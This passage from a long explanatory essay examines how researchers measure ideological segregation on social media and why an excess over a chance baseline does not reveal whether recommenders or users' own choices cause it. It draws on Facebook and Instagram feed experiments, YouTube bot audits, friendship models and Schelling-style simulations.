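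The newest measurement of this kind starts at an earlier stage, with everything that news outlets published. In *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on experts' ratings to place about a million political articles from 2019 on a left-right scale. A centrist article had an 11 percent chance of reaching 100 public shares on Facebook, while a strongly slanted one had more than a 40 percent chance. The articles users could find on the platform were therefore already more extreme than what journalists wrote, even before any selection by individual feeds.

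Braghieri and colleagues then took the gap between the average slant of articles that reached Republicans and Democrats, and scaled it so that 0 means no difference and 1 means the largest possible. The gap was 0.13 for articles that appeared in feeds and 0.16 for articles that users clicked. About 83 percent of the difference in what the two parties read was therefore already present in what the feed showed them. (These numbers aren't comparable with the 0.35, which measures whether two audiences see different news, not how far its slant differs.)

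They also estimated that feeds containing only articles shared by friends would have at least 60 percent of the polarization in actual feeds, so Pages, Groups and ranking together would account for at most 40 percent. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it combines sharing data from 2019 with friendship data from the 2015 study. It also takes friendships as given, so any effect of friend suggestions is counted in the 60 percent.

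### Sorting across platforms

All the Facebook studies leave out the first narrowing in the table, from the public to the platform's users. This omission may have been small in 2014, but it is larger now. Truth Social, which Donald Trump's media company launched in 2022, has users who are overwhelmingly on the right. Bluesky has drawn many left-leaning people away from X, particularly since the 2024 election.

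The choice of pool could change the test's result drastically. Suppose an evenly split country has two platforms of equal size, one 95 percent right-leaning and the other 95 percent left-leaning, and each person uses only one and sees a random selection of its posts. The score would be 0 within each platform but 0.81 across the country. The national score is high because most people are on the platform where their side dominates, so the average person's feed would come 90.5 percent from their own side. Using more than one platform would lower the score. A right-leaning user who divided their time equally between the right-leaning platform and an evenly mixed one would see 72.5 percent right-leaning posts and score 0.45.

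Truth Social and Bluesky are far smaller than Facebook and X, where 32 percent and 23 percent of American adults, respectively, regularly get news, according to a 2025 survey that Braghieri and colleagues cite. The national figure is therefore probably well below the example's 0.81. But migration could make a test on one platform misleading in another way. If Facebook's most partisan users moved to partisan platforms, segregation on Facebook might fall while segregation in the country rose.

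The same problem appears in data on news websites. Braghieri and colleagues used browsing records from a panel of Americans whose party registration they knew, and compared visits that began on social media with visits that began at an outlet's homepage. The gap in slant between what Republicans and Democrats read was nearly the same for both kinds of visit, at 0.52 and 0.50 points on a five-point scale. When they compared only readers of the same outlet, the gap fell to 0.01 for homepage visits but was still 0.12 for social media visits (significant only at the 10 percent level). Homepage readers had sorted themselves almost entirely by choosing an outlet, so a researcher who examined each outlet on its own would have found almost no sorting among them.

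Comparisons between platforms usually rely on scores calculated within each one. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024), for instance, cites research that found stronger segregation on Facebook than on Reddit, where even users with extreme views interacted with a mixture of people. Such scores describe how people mix on each site but don't count those who avoid one of the sites because of its politics. Wang and colleagues list measurement across platforms among the field's open problems. Each company holds records only of its own users, so the best evidence is likely to come from panels like the one Braghieri and colleagues used, which follow people from site to site.

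### Which pool for which question

The public can serve as the pool because citizens share a country, whatever platforms they use. Someone who meets only one side of the public is isolated even if all their contacts on a platform formed at random. This is the only pool that captures sorting across platforms, so it suits the question of how far people's information departs from the country's mix of opinion. But nobody meets a random sample of the country offline either, so a high score against the public can reflect a person's town, family or choice of platform, and is poor evidence against a recommender. The public's opinions are also easier to count than its posts, since many people never post about politics.

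Using the platform's users or posts as the pool holds membership fixed and measures how far members have separated from one another. A regulator interested in the whole design of a service, including its friend suggestions and Groups as well as its ranking, would have reason to start with this pool. The excess over chance then includes friendships that users brought with them from school or work, and it can also include the effects of geography. Braghieri and colleagues describe a world in which people read only local news and live apart by party, so audiences would be completely segregated even if every article were perfectly moderate.

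Followed accounts and the posts available from them are the right pools for the narrower question of whether ranking made the feed more congenial than the posts it had to choose from. Available posts are the better pool because they account for who posted that day, but usually only the company has that record. A low score rules out only ranking as a cause. The platform's follow suggestions also helped determine which posts were available, so a company that reports only this score leaves out the effect of part of its own software.

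The posts users were shown are the pool for judging what they do with their feed. Comparing their behavior with this pool is still an imperfect test of taste, because the recommender decides which posts come first and people can read a headline without clicking. Clicked articles can serve as the pool only for later steps, such as sharing, and are not a sensible baseline for the feed that produced the clicks.

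No pool isolates the recommender's full effect. Comparing the feed with posts from random users also counts the effect of users' own choice of friends, while comparing it with friends' posts misses the effect of the platform's friend suggestions. The two comparisons can still give rough limits if neither users' choices nor the platform's suggestions favoured friends from the other side. For liberals on Facebook in 2014, the software lowered the cross-cutting share of the feed by between 1 percentage point (measured against friends' posts) and 23 points (measured against random users). The true figure was probably much nearer 1, because most Facebook friendships at the time came from family, school and work.

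## Why an excess does not show its cause

Inbreeding homophily, the excess over the baseline, can come from clubs, workplaces and related traits as well as from preference. When McPherson and colleagues named the two components, they warned in a footnote that inbreeding homophily "does not in any sense indicate choice or agency purified of structural factors". So if a conservative user's feed is 80 percent conservative on a 60 percent conservative platform, the extra 20 points do not show that the user wanted a more conservative feed.

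Their review gives an example of such a trait. The sociologist Peter Blau expected the sizes of groups to predict how often their members intermarry, but this failed for black and white Americans. In areas where black people made up more of the population, the two groups also differed more in education and income. Once Blau and his colleagues allowed for those differences, group size did predict intermarriage. A researcher who looked only at race could have mistaken part of the effect of class for a racial preference.

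Researchers who study friendship usually try to separate two causes. Preference bias is a person's tendency to accept or value same-side contacts more than others when both are available. Meeting bias is a tendency to meet same-side contacts more often than their share of the pool implies. Clubs and classes can create meeting bias in a school, and a recommender can create it in a feed.

### Separating choice from opportunity in a school

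Currarini, Jackson and Pin (2010), in *Identifying the roles of race-based choice and chance in high school friendship*, estimated both biases from friendship records alone, without any record of who met whom. They extended their earlier economic model, which treats making friends as a kind of party. Students arrive without friends, meet other students at random (though perhaps with a bias towards their own race), and leave when one more friend is no longer worth the time. The satisfaction of a student with s friends of the same race and d friends of other races is

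U = (s + γd)^α

The preference bias is γ. If γ is 0.75, a friend of another race is worth three quarters as much as a friend of the same race, and if γ is 1, the student is indifferent to race. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, so each additional friend adds less to the student's payoff than the one before. The time spent at the party to make each friend lowers that payoff by a fixed amount, c.

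A second equation describes the meetings:

q = (the group's share of the people at the party)^(1/β)

Here q is the share of a student's meetings that are with their own group, and β is the meeting bias. If a group makes up half the party, 50 percent of its members' meetings are with each other when β is 1, 71 percent when β is 2 and 91 percent when β is 7.

The model assumes that students befriend everybody they meet. The same-race share of their friendships therefore equals q and reveals nothing directly about their preferences. Preferences affect the number of friends instead, because a student who values same-race friends more has a better reason to stay at a party full of them. The number of friends, t, that gives the student the most satisfaction after costs is

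t = (α/c)^(1/(1 − α)) × (γ + (1 − γ)q)^(α/(1 − α))

If γ is 1, the second bracket equals 1 and the number of friends does not depend on the racial mix. The lower γ is, the more steeply t rises with q. Currarini and colleagues observed both t and q, so they looked for the values of γ that best explained why some groups in a school had more friends than others. Comparing groups within the same school removes c, which nobody can observe. The number of friends each group makes also determines its share of the party, and the gap between that share and q gives β.

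The data came from the same 84 high schools as their earlier study. The schools took part in Add Health, a national survey of American adolescents, in 1994 and 1995. Students could name up to five friends of each sex. The last column of the table gives the result of the meeting formula for a group that makes up half of the party.

| Students | Preference bias (γ) | Meeting bias (β) | Same-race meetings at half the party |
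|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.90 | 7 | 91% |
| Black | 0.55 | 7.5 | 91% |
| Hispanic | 0.65 | 2.5 | 76% |
| White | 0.75 | 1 | 50% |

Asian and black students have almost the same meeting bias but very different preferences. With the estimated α of 0.55, a black student whose same-race meetings rose from 20 to 80 percent would make about 54 percent more friends, while an Asian student would make only about 8 percent more. White students show no meeting bias, so their excess comes from preference. They stay longer where there are many white students, which raises the white share of the party.

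If these figures are right, schools would need different remedies for different groups. Mixing up clubs and classes might do a good deal for Asian students and little for white ones. Meeting biases also differed significantly in schools with more than 1,000 students, where β was 9 instead of 6 for black students, 6.5 instead of 2 for Hispanic students, and 3 instead of 6.5 for Asian students. One plausible reason is that large schools can support more specialised clubs and more separate academic tracks. Preferences did not differ significantly with school size.

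### How firm the estimates are

A draft from the previous year, *Identifying Sources of Racial Homophily in High School Friendship Networks* (Currarini, Jackson and Pin, 2009), used the same survey and nearly the same model but ranked the groups' preferences differently. In the draft, white students had the strongest preference for their own race, with a γ of 0.65, and black and Hispanic students had the weakest, with 0.85. In the published version, black students have the strongest. The main change seems to be that the published estimates weight schools by size. The five meeting biases are the same in both versions, so they seem more robust, but they also changed when the draft left out groups that made up less than 6 percent of a school. The bias for Asian students fell from 7 to 4.5.

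The meeting formula also fits small groups poorly. For a group that makes up 5 percent of the people available to meet, a β of 7 implies that 65 percent of its members' meetings are with each other. The draft's fitted curves for Asian students' actual friendships give only about 20 to 27 percent for a group of that size, depending on the school. The estimates probably describe middle-sized groups best.

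A more basic problem is that the model can count students' choices as meeting bias. Students choose their clubs, sports and parties, and Currarini and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated preferences for this reason. Schools with more clubs and athletic activities tended to have a larger excess (a correlation of 0.26). The *Supporting Information* of Currarini, Jackson and Pin (2010) also states the assumption that students accept whomever they meet. If real students turn some people down, the refusals lower the share of friends from other races, and the model can only count this as meeting bias.

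*Supplementary Material to "An Economic Model of Friendship"* (Currarini, Jackson and Pin, 2007) models students who can refuse more friends once they have enough. With two groups, both can then show an excess of same-group friendships even though meetings are completely unbiased. The earlier argument that there must be some bias in meetings, because unbiased meetings cannot give every group an excess, therefore depends on nobody being turned down.

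### The same excess from the software or from the user

A recommender can replace the party in this model, because it largely determines which posts a user sees. Suppose half of a platform's posts lean left and half lean right. Users could end up with mostly congenial posts, meaning posts that share their leaning, in two ways.

| | Congenial share of posts on offer | What users accept | Congenial share of accepted posts | Coleman's index |
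|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased system | 71% | Everything | 71% | 0.41 |
| Choosy users | 50% | All congenial posts, 41% of the others | 71% | 0.41 |

The biased system has a β of 2, so it offers congenial posts at a rate of 0.5^(1/2), or 0.707, and users take whatever comes. The other system is neutral. Out of every 100 posts it offers, users accept all 50 congenial ones and 41 percent of the remaining 50, which is about 20.7. Congenial posts make up 50 of the 70.7 that they accept, which is again 0.707. In both cases the excess on Coleman's index is (0.707 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.41. (The acceptance rate is also 41 percent, but that is a coincidence of choosing β = 2.)

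The ratio to chance is also 1.41 in both cases. No index can be used to distinguish them, because every index is calculated from the accepted posts, which are the same in both. A larger sample would only make the estimate more precise. Many combinations of the two causes also give 71 percent. For example, a system could offer 61 percent congenial posts to users who accept all of those and 64 percent of the others. If the company made its software neutral, the congenial share of what users accept would fall to 50 percent in the first row of the table, stay at 71 percent in the second, and fall to 61 percent in the mixed example.

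The high school method would not help here because it assumes that people accept everything. A researcher who applied its meeting formula to the choosy users would set q at 0.71 and conclude that β is 2, wrongly attributing the effect of the users' refusals to a neutral system.

A record of what the system offered would distinguish the two rows. Facebook's researchers had such a record when they compared the posts users saw with the posts they clicked. But the record would not explain why the system offered those posts. A recommender that learns from clicks could begin neutral and, as users declined uncongenial posts, start offering 71 percent congenial ones, gradually moving from the second row to the first.

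Comparing platforms does not show the cause either. *Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that heavily curated platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and TikTok show stronger ideological clustering than Reddit or Gab, and treats curation as a core mechanism behind echo chambers. But most of Gab's users are on the far right, so clustering within the site would be low under almost any software. The pattern could therefore come from which platforms people choose.

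A small meeting bias can still matter. *Why echo chambers form and network interventions fail* (2018) describes simulations in which people add and drop contacts while influencing one another's opinions. When the system slightly amplified users' own preferences in the contacts it offered, the network could split into quite segregated camps, because new contacts arrived faster than people could influence the ones they had. Offering contacts more varied than users would have picked had the opposite effect. The paper therefore cautions against concluding, from studies such as Facebook's, that a recommender is unimportant because its measured effect is small next to users' own choices. We cannot estimate from these simulations how quickly a real platform would become segregated. But they do show why the one-percentage-point reduction in cross-cutting news that ranking caused for Facebook's liberals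 in 2014 is not an upper limit on its effect over several years.

### Why the number of contacts is a poor clue in a feed

The high school model separates preferences from opportunities because the number of friends a student makes varies with the mix of people available. The nearest equivalent in a feed is the number of posts a user looks at, or the time spent looking. If users scroll further when more posts are congenial, a researcher might conclude that they prefer congenial posts.

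In a school, though, no one person or program decides both whom a student meets and how interesting the party is. A recommender influences both whose posts a user sees and how interesting the feed is. X's software, for instance, ranks posts by the reactions it predicts, so the calculation that raises the share of congenial posts may also bring in funnier videos, fresher news and more posts about the user's hobbies, any of which could keep the user scrolling.

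Suppose one group's feeds are 80 percent congenial and another's are 60 percent, and the first group looks at 20 percent more posts. If both groups have the same preferences, the formula for t, with the α that Currarini and colleagues estimated, gives a γ of 0.39, which means that users value a post from the other side 39 percent as much as a congenial one. The platform's records would be the same if half of the 20 percent gap came from the first group being shown better videos, in which case the correct γ would be 0.65, or if all of it did, in which case γ would be 1 and users would have no political preference.

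People who scroll more also leave more data, which probably helps the recommender find posts they like, so heavy use might cause a congenial feed rather than result from it. Heavy and light users also differ in how much free time they have. In the school model, the cost of time cancels out because the groups being compared attend the same school, but a platform's users live very different lives, so no such comparison is available. It also isn't obvious what counts as accepting a post. A student who turns down a friendship has made a decision, but someone who scrolls past a headline may have read it with interest.

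*Homophily in preferences or meetings?* (Alvarez, Pinto and Ponczek, 2022) offers a later method for separating the two biases. It models friendships as forming over repeated rounds and applies the model to classrooms in Brazil. The method can estimate how friendships would change if pupils met differently, which is close to what a researcher wants to know about a recommender. But a personalised feed, unlike a classroom's meeting rule, adjusts to each person's past choices. A company could avoid this problem by changing the political mix at random while keeping the posts equally interesting, but it would then be running an experiment and could measure the effect on exposure directly.

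### Shared groups and friends of friends

An excess can also arise when users have little preference for their own side and the recommender has no bias towards it. Suppose that on an evenly divided platform 80 percent of the people who post about fishing are conservative. A conservative who follows only fishing accounts will see posts from a group that is 80 percent conservative, even if politics played no part in what the user chose or the software recommended. Sociologists call this induced homophily. *Origins of Homophily in an Evolving Social Network* (Kossinets and Watts, 2009) defines it as the similarity that would result from random mixing within groups, given who belongs to which group, and uses "choice homophily" only for similarity beyond that.

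Choice homophily is the excess measured against the group's own mix of people, so it leaves out any earlier choice to join the group in order to meet a certain kind of person.

Kossinets and Watts watched this happen in a year of e-mail records, with more than seven million messages, for 30,396 students, staff and faculty at a large American university. They counted two people as tied if each had written to the other within the past 60 days. They scored the similarity of each pair from 0 to 6 by counting matches in gender, age, status, field, year and whether they came from the United States, and recorded which new ties formed each day.

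Among all pairs, the most similar people were about 50 times as likely to form a tie as the least similar, a gap that could be mistaken for a very strong preference. Among pairs who already had a mutual contact, they were only about four times as likely. Among pairs who shared a group, which Kossinets and Watts inferred from how many mass e-mails both had received, similarity made practically no difference. About 60 percent of new ties joined people with a mutual contact and about 30 percent joined people in the same group, with some overlap. Most people therefore picked their contacts from a small set of people already like them, and were not very selective within it.

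Preferences might still have shaped the set. Among pairs who had not shared a group in the autumn, the most similar were roughly 300 times as likely as the least similar to share one in the spring. Students in the same field and year take the same courses, which would explain much of this. But some may have joined a group because of who was in it, and the e-mail records cannot show their reasons. Kossinets and Watts conclude that choice and structure reinforce each other. They speculate that even a weak preference could produce a strong pattern over many rounds, as similar people join the same groups, meet one another's contacts and so come within reach of more similar people.

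The data did not include race, income or political opinion, and people at a university often write to colleagues because their work requires it, so the figures don't apply to politics on a social network. The mechanism may well apply there, because platforms do something similar when they suggest contacts. *Control over Recommendation Algorithms in Heterogeneous Modular Systems with Dynamic Opinions*, a 2026 review, describes a link recommender that proposes new contacts based on similar attributes or similar positions in the network. If it proposes mostly friends of friends, it can pass on an existing excess without using data on anyone's politics.

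Friends of friends can strengthen or dilute the excess, depending on how people choose among them. In the model of Bramoullé and colleagues, they dilute it if users search among them without bias. The contacts of long-standing members then gradually approach the mix of the whole population, while those of newer members still reflect the bias of their first meetings. The amplification that Kossinets and Watts describe requires some preference to operate again at each round. The excess could therefore grow on one platform and shrink on another, even if both use the same friend-suggestion software.

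Friends can influence each other's opinions, but not their age or gender, so friends who agree about politics may have become alike after they became friends. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of mathematical models of opinion, describes one by Fränken and Pilditch in which information spreads through a fixed network and people revise their beliefs in response. Echo chambers form in that model although nobody chooses contacts by opinion. If 80 percent of the ties in a network join people on the same side, a single snapshot does not show whether users chose like-minded contacts or came to agree with the contacts they had.

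### Segregation from people who leave when they are nearly alone

Even where users do sort themselves by opinion, a large excess need not mean that they wanted one. The economist Thomas Schelling showed this for housing in 1971. In the standard version of his model, people move if fewer than about 30 percent of their neighbours are like them. Nobody objects to a mixed neighbourhood, but each move changes the mix of residents in both the old neighbourhood and the new one, which prompts other people to move, and the city ends up highly segregated.

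*Echo chambers can emerge without algorithmic personalization or a preference for homogeneity* (Törnberg, 2026) adapts the model to online communities such as forums and group chats. The simulation randomly assigns 2,000 users, each with one of two fixed opinions, to 20 communities. In each round, every user gets one turn on average to meet ten random members of their community. If the share of them who agree with the user is at or below a threshold θ, the user moves to another community picked at random. The simulation runs for 50 rounds and has no recommender.

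When θ is close to zero, the communities stay mixed. The outcome changes sharply at about 0.1. At 0.12 the communities become strongly segregated, even though users leave only when at most one of the ten people they meet agrees with them. At 0.2 they separate completely within a few rounds. Varying the number of users from 1,000 to 8,000, or communities from 10 to 80, made little difference.

The change is sudden because small imbalances within communities grow. In an evenly split community, the chance that at most one of ten random people agrees with a user is about 1 percent. That chance, repeated each round, is enough to make the communities slightly uneven, and members of the minority then become more likely to leave. In a community split 70 to 30, a member of the minority has a 15 percent chance of meeting at most one ally, compared with about 0.014 percent for a member of the majority.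 The minority member is therefore about a thousand times as likely to leave in any given round.

The paper's title goes a little too far, because users who leave when almost everyone disagrees with them do have a preference. An earlier version, *Online Homogeneity Can Emerge Without Filtering Algorithms or Homophily Preferences* (Törnberg, 2025), says that "a weak homophily preference" governs their moves. These users would be content with two allies in ten, but they end up with nearly ten in ten. The excess on Coleman's index would be close to 1, and treating it as a measure of preference would badly overestimate how much these users dislike disagreement.

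The evidence that real people behave this way is thin. Törnberg examined comments from 2008 to 2015 in r/MensRights, a Reddit community that became more ideologically uniform over that period, and measured how far each user's language was from the community's average in a given month. Of the users closest to the average, 13.5 percent stopped posting for at least six months, compared with 20.0 percent of those furthest from it. Users who write differently may disagree with the community or may be interested in other topics, and people stop posting for many reasons. Törnberg presents the analysis as a plausibility check. It covers one community and does not test the model's central claim, that departures set off further departures.

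The mechanism also depends on people interacting in groups. Someone who leaves a forum changes its composition for everyone who stays, whereas someone who unfollows an account mainly changes their own feed. In the 2025 version, Törnberg concluded that the cascade is unlikely on networks such as X or Facebook, and that those networks should not become more uniform than their users want. *Positive algorithmic bias cannot stop fragmentation in homophilic networks* (2020) discusses a model that gives reason for less confidence in that conclusion. In this model, people are more likely to cut a tie the more they differ from the contact, and segregation always emerges unless something counteracts it. It emerges slowly and without a cascade, but a modest aversion could still produce a large excess given enough time. Törnberg's model better fits Reddit, Facebook Groups and perhaps whole platforms,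 which people can leave as they leave a forum.

Törnberg modeled a recommender as a filter that selects a fixed fraction of each user's ten encounters from people who agree with the user, with the threshold θ at 0.1. Stronger filters left the communities less segregated, and users met more people who disagreed with them than they did without a filter. This follows almost directly from the rules, because a filter that supplies two allies out of ten keeps every user above the threshold, so nobody leaves and the communities stay evenly mixed. About 60 percent of encounters are then with people who agree, compared with nearly all of them once unfiltered communities have separated. Real users can also respond to disagreement by arguing or ignoring it, so the size of the effect means little outside the simulation. But a researcher who measured the filtered communities would find an excess of 0.2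 on Coleman's index and see that the filter was adding encounters with people who agree. The researcher could easily conclude that removing the filter would make the communities more mixed, although in this model it would segregate them almost completely.

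## Experiments that change the recommender and keep the users

Törnberg could tell that the simulated filter kept communities mixed only by also running the simulation without it. Researchers who study a real platform need the same kind of comparison, with the same people on a different system. The system contribution is the change in congenial exposure when the same users move from a reference system to the actual one:

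system contribution = congenial share on the actual system − congenial share on the reference system

A positive figure means that the software shows people more content from their own side than the alternative would, and a negative figure means less. Users bring the same friends, habits and tastes to both systems, so the difference comes from the change of system. Because nobody can use two feeds at once, researchers randomly assign people to one system or the other and compare the group averages, or they train automated accounts to copy a real person's behaviour.

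### The choice of reference system

The definition doesn't specify the reference system, and the result can depend heavily on which one is used. For example, the conservative user's feed is 80 percent conservative, but conservative posts might make up 70 percent of the platform's most popular ones.

| Reference system | Congenial share | System contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Followed accounts, newest post first | 78% | 2 points |
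| The platform's most popular posts | 70% | 10 points |
| Random posts from the platform | 60% | 20 points |

The chronological feed is the right reference if the question is whether users should be able to turn the ranking off. A list of the most popular posts removes personalisation but still favours posts that get engagement. Random selection from the platform is the chance baseline, so measuring the system's contribution against it counts the whole excess over chance, including the part that comes from the user's own choice of accounts.

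*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* uses a version of the popularity reference. Its researchers ran automated accounts, whose feeds skewed Republican, and calculated what those accounts would have received if recommendations had depended only on visible engagement, such as plays, likes, comments and followers. This checks whether Republican videos appeared more often simply because they were more popular. But a video's play count depends partly on how often TikTok has already recommended it, so a popularity reference can include some of the recommender's own influence, which the comparison then misses.

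### When users and software reinforce each other

Even with a fixed reference system, the result can depend on whose exposure the researcher measures. In the invented example below, neutral users pick posts without regard to politics, while partisans skip some posts they disagree with. The figures are the congenial share of the posts people read.

| | Random feed | Personalised feed | Added by the feed |
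|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral users | 50% | 52% | 2 points |
| Partisans | 60% | 75% | 15 points |
| Added by partisanship | 10 points | 23 points | |

Partisans on the personalised feed read 25 points more congenial content than neutral users on the random one. If a researcher changes the feed first, the feed accounts for 2 of those points and partisanship for 23. If the researcher changes the users first, partisanship accounts for 10 and the feed for 15. The two causes interact because a personalised feed learns from clicks, and neutral users' clicks carry little political information. The interaction is 75 − 60 − 52 + 50 = 13 points, which neither cause would produce alone.

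Dividing the 13 points equally would give the feed 8.5 points and partisanship 16.5, but an equal split is only a convention. The system contribution requires no split because it keeps the users fixed. It is 15 points for partisans and 2 for neutral users. On a platform where a tenth of users are partisans, the average would be 3.3 points, which would describe neither group well. When the causes interact, no single percentage of an echo chamber can be attributed to the algorithm.

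### Facebook and Instagram without the ranking

The largest experiments on real feeds took place around the 2020 American election, in a collaboration between Meta and academic researchers. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned consenting Facebook and Instagram users to the normal ranked feed or a chronological one from 24 September to 23 December. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

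Messing's *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* reverses this comparison, using the chronological feed as the baseline for Facebook's ranking. The ranking showed people a larger share of content from like-minded sources and also a larger share from sources on the other side. Both shares could rise because the share from moderate and mixed sources fell. An index that divides all content into congenial and opposing would miss this.

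These figures cover all posts, not just political ones. For political content alone, the ranking reduced exposure to like-minded sources, and Messing takes this as evidence against a filter bubble. But the ranking also reduced political content in general, which weakens that evidence. Suppose 12 of every 100 posts in a chronological feed are political and 7 of those are from like-minded sources, while in a ranked feed 10 of every 100 are political and 6 of those are from like-minded sources. The ranked feed has fewer like-minded political posts, but they make up a slightly larger share of its political content, 60 percent instead of 58. Still, the result suggests that turning the ranking off would not have reduced users' exposure to like-minded political posts.

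### Emergency measures during the experiment

Facebook's ranked feed, which served as the comparison, changed while the experiment was running. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to it, and that the report of the experiment did not mention them. The changes were meant to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible after the election.

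Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 percent lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Using separate data on views of news links, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24 percent from 3 November 2020 to early March 2021. They argue that the emergency changes may explain a considerable part of the difference between the feeds. That difference may therefore not show how well Facebook's ranking normally protects people from misinformation.

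The experiment lasted 91 days, 51 of them on or after 3 November. If the measures cut untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 24 percent on those 51 days and did not affect the chronological feed, a rough calculation suggests that without the measures the ranked feed would have had about 32 percent less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. The ranking would still have reduced untrustworthy content, but by less than the experiment found. Bagchi and colleagues also caution that they defined untrustworthy sources differently from Guess and colleagues, and that a surge of election misinformation may have hidden some of the measures' effect.

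The measures' effect on congenial exposure is less clear. If untrustworthy news was also mostly partisan, they may have reduced congenial content too, making Facebook's usual contribution look smaller than it was. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. Bagchi and colleagues reply that the system in the control group was changing during the experiment. Platforms do not have to register software changes the way researchers register their plans before an experiment, and the public still does not know the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes. Messing mentions reports that Facebook decided in 2021 to lower the ranking of political content, so these results are now evidence about a past version of the feed.

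### A feed with fewer like-minded sources

A second experiment, over the same three months, changed only one part of the ranking. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied 23,377 Facebook users and, for about half of them, demoted all content from friends, Pages and Groups that shared the user's estimated politics. They demoted it as far as they could without leaving some people's feeds nearly empty.

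| Source of the content | Normal feed | Like-minded sources demoted |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| From the other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

The share of the feed from like-minded sources fell by 17.5 percentage points, but the share from sources on the other side rose by only 7.2. Most of the difference went to sources with no clear leaning, probably because people have few friends and Pages from the other side.

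The 17.5 points measure how much a company can change exposure by changing its ranking, but not how much Facebook's normal ranking contributes, because the alternative feed was designed to show less from the user's side. A neutral feed would presumably fall between the two. The categories also depend on who posted something, so a like-minded friend's recipe counted as like-minded content. Only about 7 percent of what the median user saw was political.

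Users partly resisted the change. They engaged less with like-minded content overall because they saw less of it, but they reacted to, commented on or reshared a larger fraction of what remained. They saw more content from the other side but engaged with a smaller fraction of it. A ranking system that learns from engagement would treat these reactions as a signal to restore the like-minded posts, and the demotion in the experiment presumably had to keep overriding that signal.

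### Everyone else stays on the old feed

About 231 million Americans used Facebook each month in late 2020, and the experiments changed the feeds of a tiny fraction of them. The participants' friends still had the normal feed, which continued to influence what those friends read, reshared and argued about. Statisticians call this problem interference, meaning that one person's result depends on which system other people are using.

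Moving the conservative user alone to a chronological feed lowers the congenial share from 80 to 78 percent. But the friends who supply the congenial posts find much of what they reshare in their own ranked feeds. If everyone switched, the friends might come across fewer conservative posts worth resharing, and the congenial share of the available posts might fall to 72 percent. The system contribution would then be 8 points for the whole platform, although an accurate experiment on individuals would measure 2.

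The error could also be in the opposite direction. The chronological feed increased how much untrustworthy content people saw in 2020, so if everyone had used one, people might have had more of it to share. People on the chronological feed also spent less time on Facebook and Instagram. If a whole country did the same, there would be fewer new posts, and publishers would have less reason to write for the ranking. An experiment with a few thousand participants is too small to give publishers a reason to change.

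An experiment on individuals is therefore a good way to learn what would happen if one user switched feeds. A regulator considering a rule for everybody needs an experiment on larger units, such as whole groups of friends or whole regions. Even these units aren't fully isolated from one another, because people have friends elsewhere and read national news. Companies would have to run such tests themselves or let outsiders run them.

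### Automated copies of YouTube users

Outside researchers cannot change YouTube's recommender, so some have held it constant and varied the user. For *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) selected 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each from the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans, collected from October 2021 to December 2022. Of these histories, 32 were centrist and 93 contained substantial amounts of far-right content, a type that made up only about 1 percent of all the histories collected.

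Four logged-in bots watched the first 60 videos of each history, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the person's remaining 60 videos. Of the other three, one clicked the top video in the sidebar, one clicked a random video from the sidebar's top 30, and one clicked a random video from the homepage's top 15. Hosseinmardi and colleagues repeated the procedure up to three times per history in early 2023 and scored each video by the political leaning of its channel.

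On average, the bots that followed rules watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the bots that copied the real person. The gap was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right content in the history. Each additional far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003, depending on the rule, so thirty would widen it by 0.06 to 0.09, about one standard deviation of the video scores. Hosseinmardi and colleagues concluded that preferences mostly determine what people watch and that the recommender, if anything, has a moderating influence.

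The first half of that conclusion is stronger than the design supports. None of the bots used YouTube without its recommender, so the experiment only compares two ways of clicking. The real histories may also include many videos that YouTube had recommended. In the two-by-two example, partisans read 75 percent congenial posts on the personalised feed and 60 percent on the random one. Suppose a bot with a partisan's history clicks at random on the personalised feed and gets 65 percent. By the bot method, the personalised feed appears to have a moderating effect because 65 is less than 75, even though it raises partisans' congenial share by 15 points over the random feed. The experiment is good evidence against a narrower claim, that automatically following YouTube's recommendations leads heavy far-right viewers to videos further right than those they already watch.

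This also helps explain why audits of YouTube seem to disagree. An audit with 100,000 automated accounts argued that YouTube directs right-wing users to ideologically extreme content (cited in Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*). Partisan accounts can receive partisan recommendations, as that audit found, and still watch less partisan videos than the people they imitate.

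In a second experiment, Hosseinmardi and colleagues trained bots on 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history, then switched them to a centrist's. With either history length, far-right videos practically disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos. The homepage changed more slowly, especially after the longer history, and even in the short-history test it still had a few far-right videos after 90 steps. YouTube's sidebar evidently depended on recent viewing, so people who changed their habits could stop getting partisan recommendations there fairly quickly, though few heavy viewers are likely to change as abruptly as the bots did.

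The bots also went through several months of viewing in two or three days, and the data did not cover mobile phones. YouTube had changed its recommender substantially in 2019, so the results do not show whether earlier complaints about it were justified.

### Real users who follow instructions

*Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Brown, Bisbee and colleagues, 2026) drew renewed attention to the subject in June 2026. The study used the real accounts of 1,639 American users, recruited in the autumn of 2020, and gave each user a random starting video from a set of 24. Some participants then clicked whichever recommendation interested them most, while others followed a rule, such as always clicking the second recommendation. A browser plug-in recorded everything YouTube offered.

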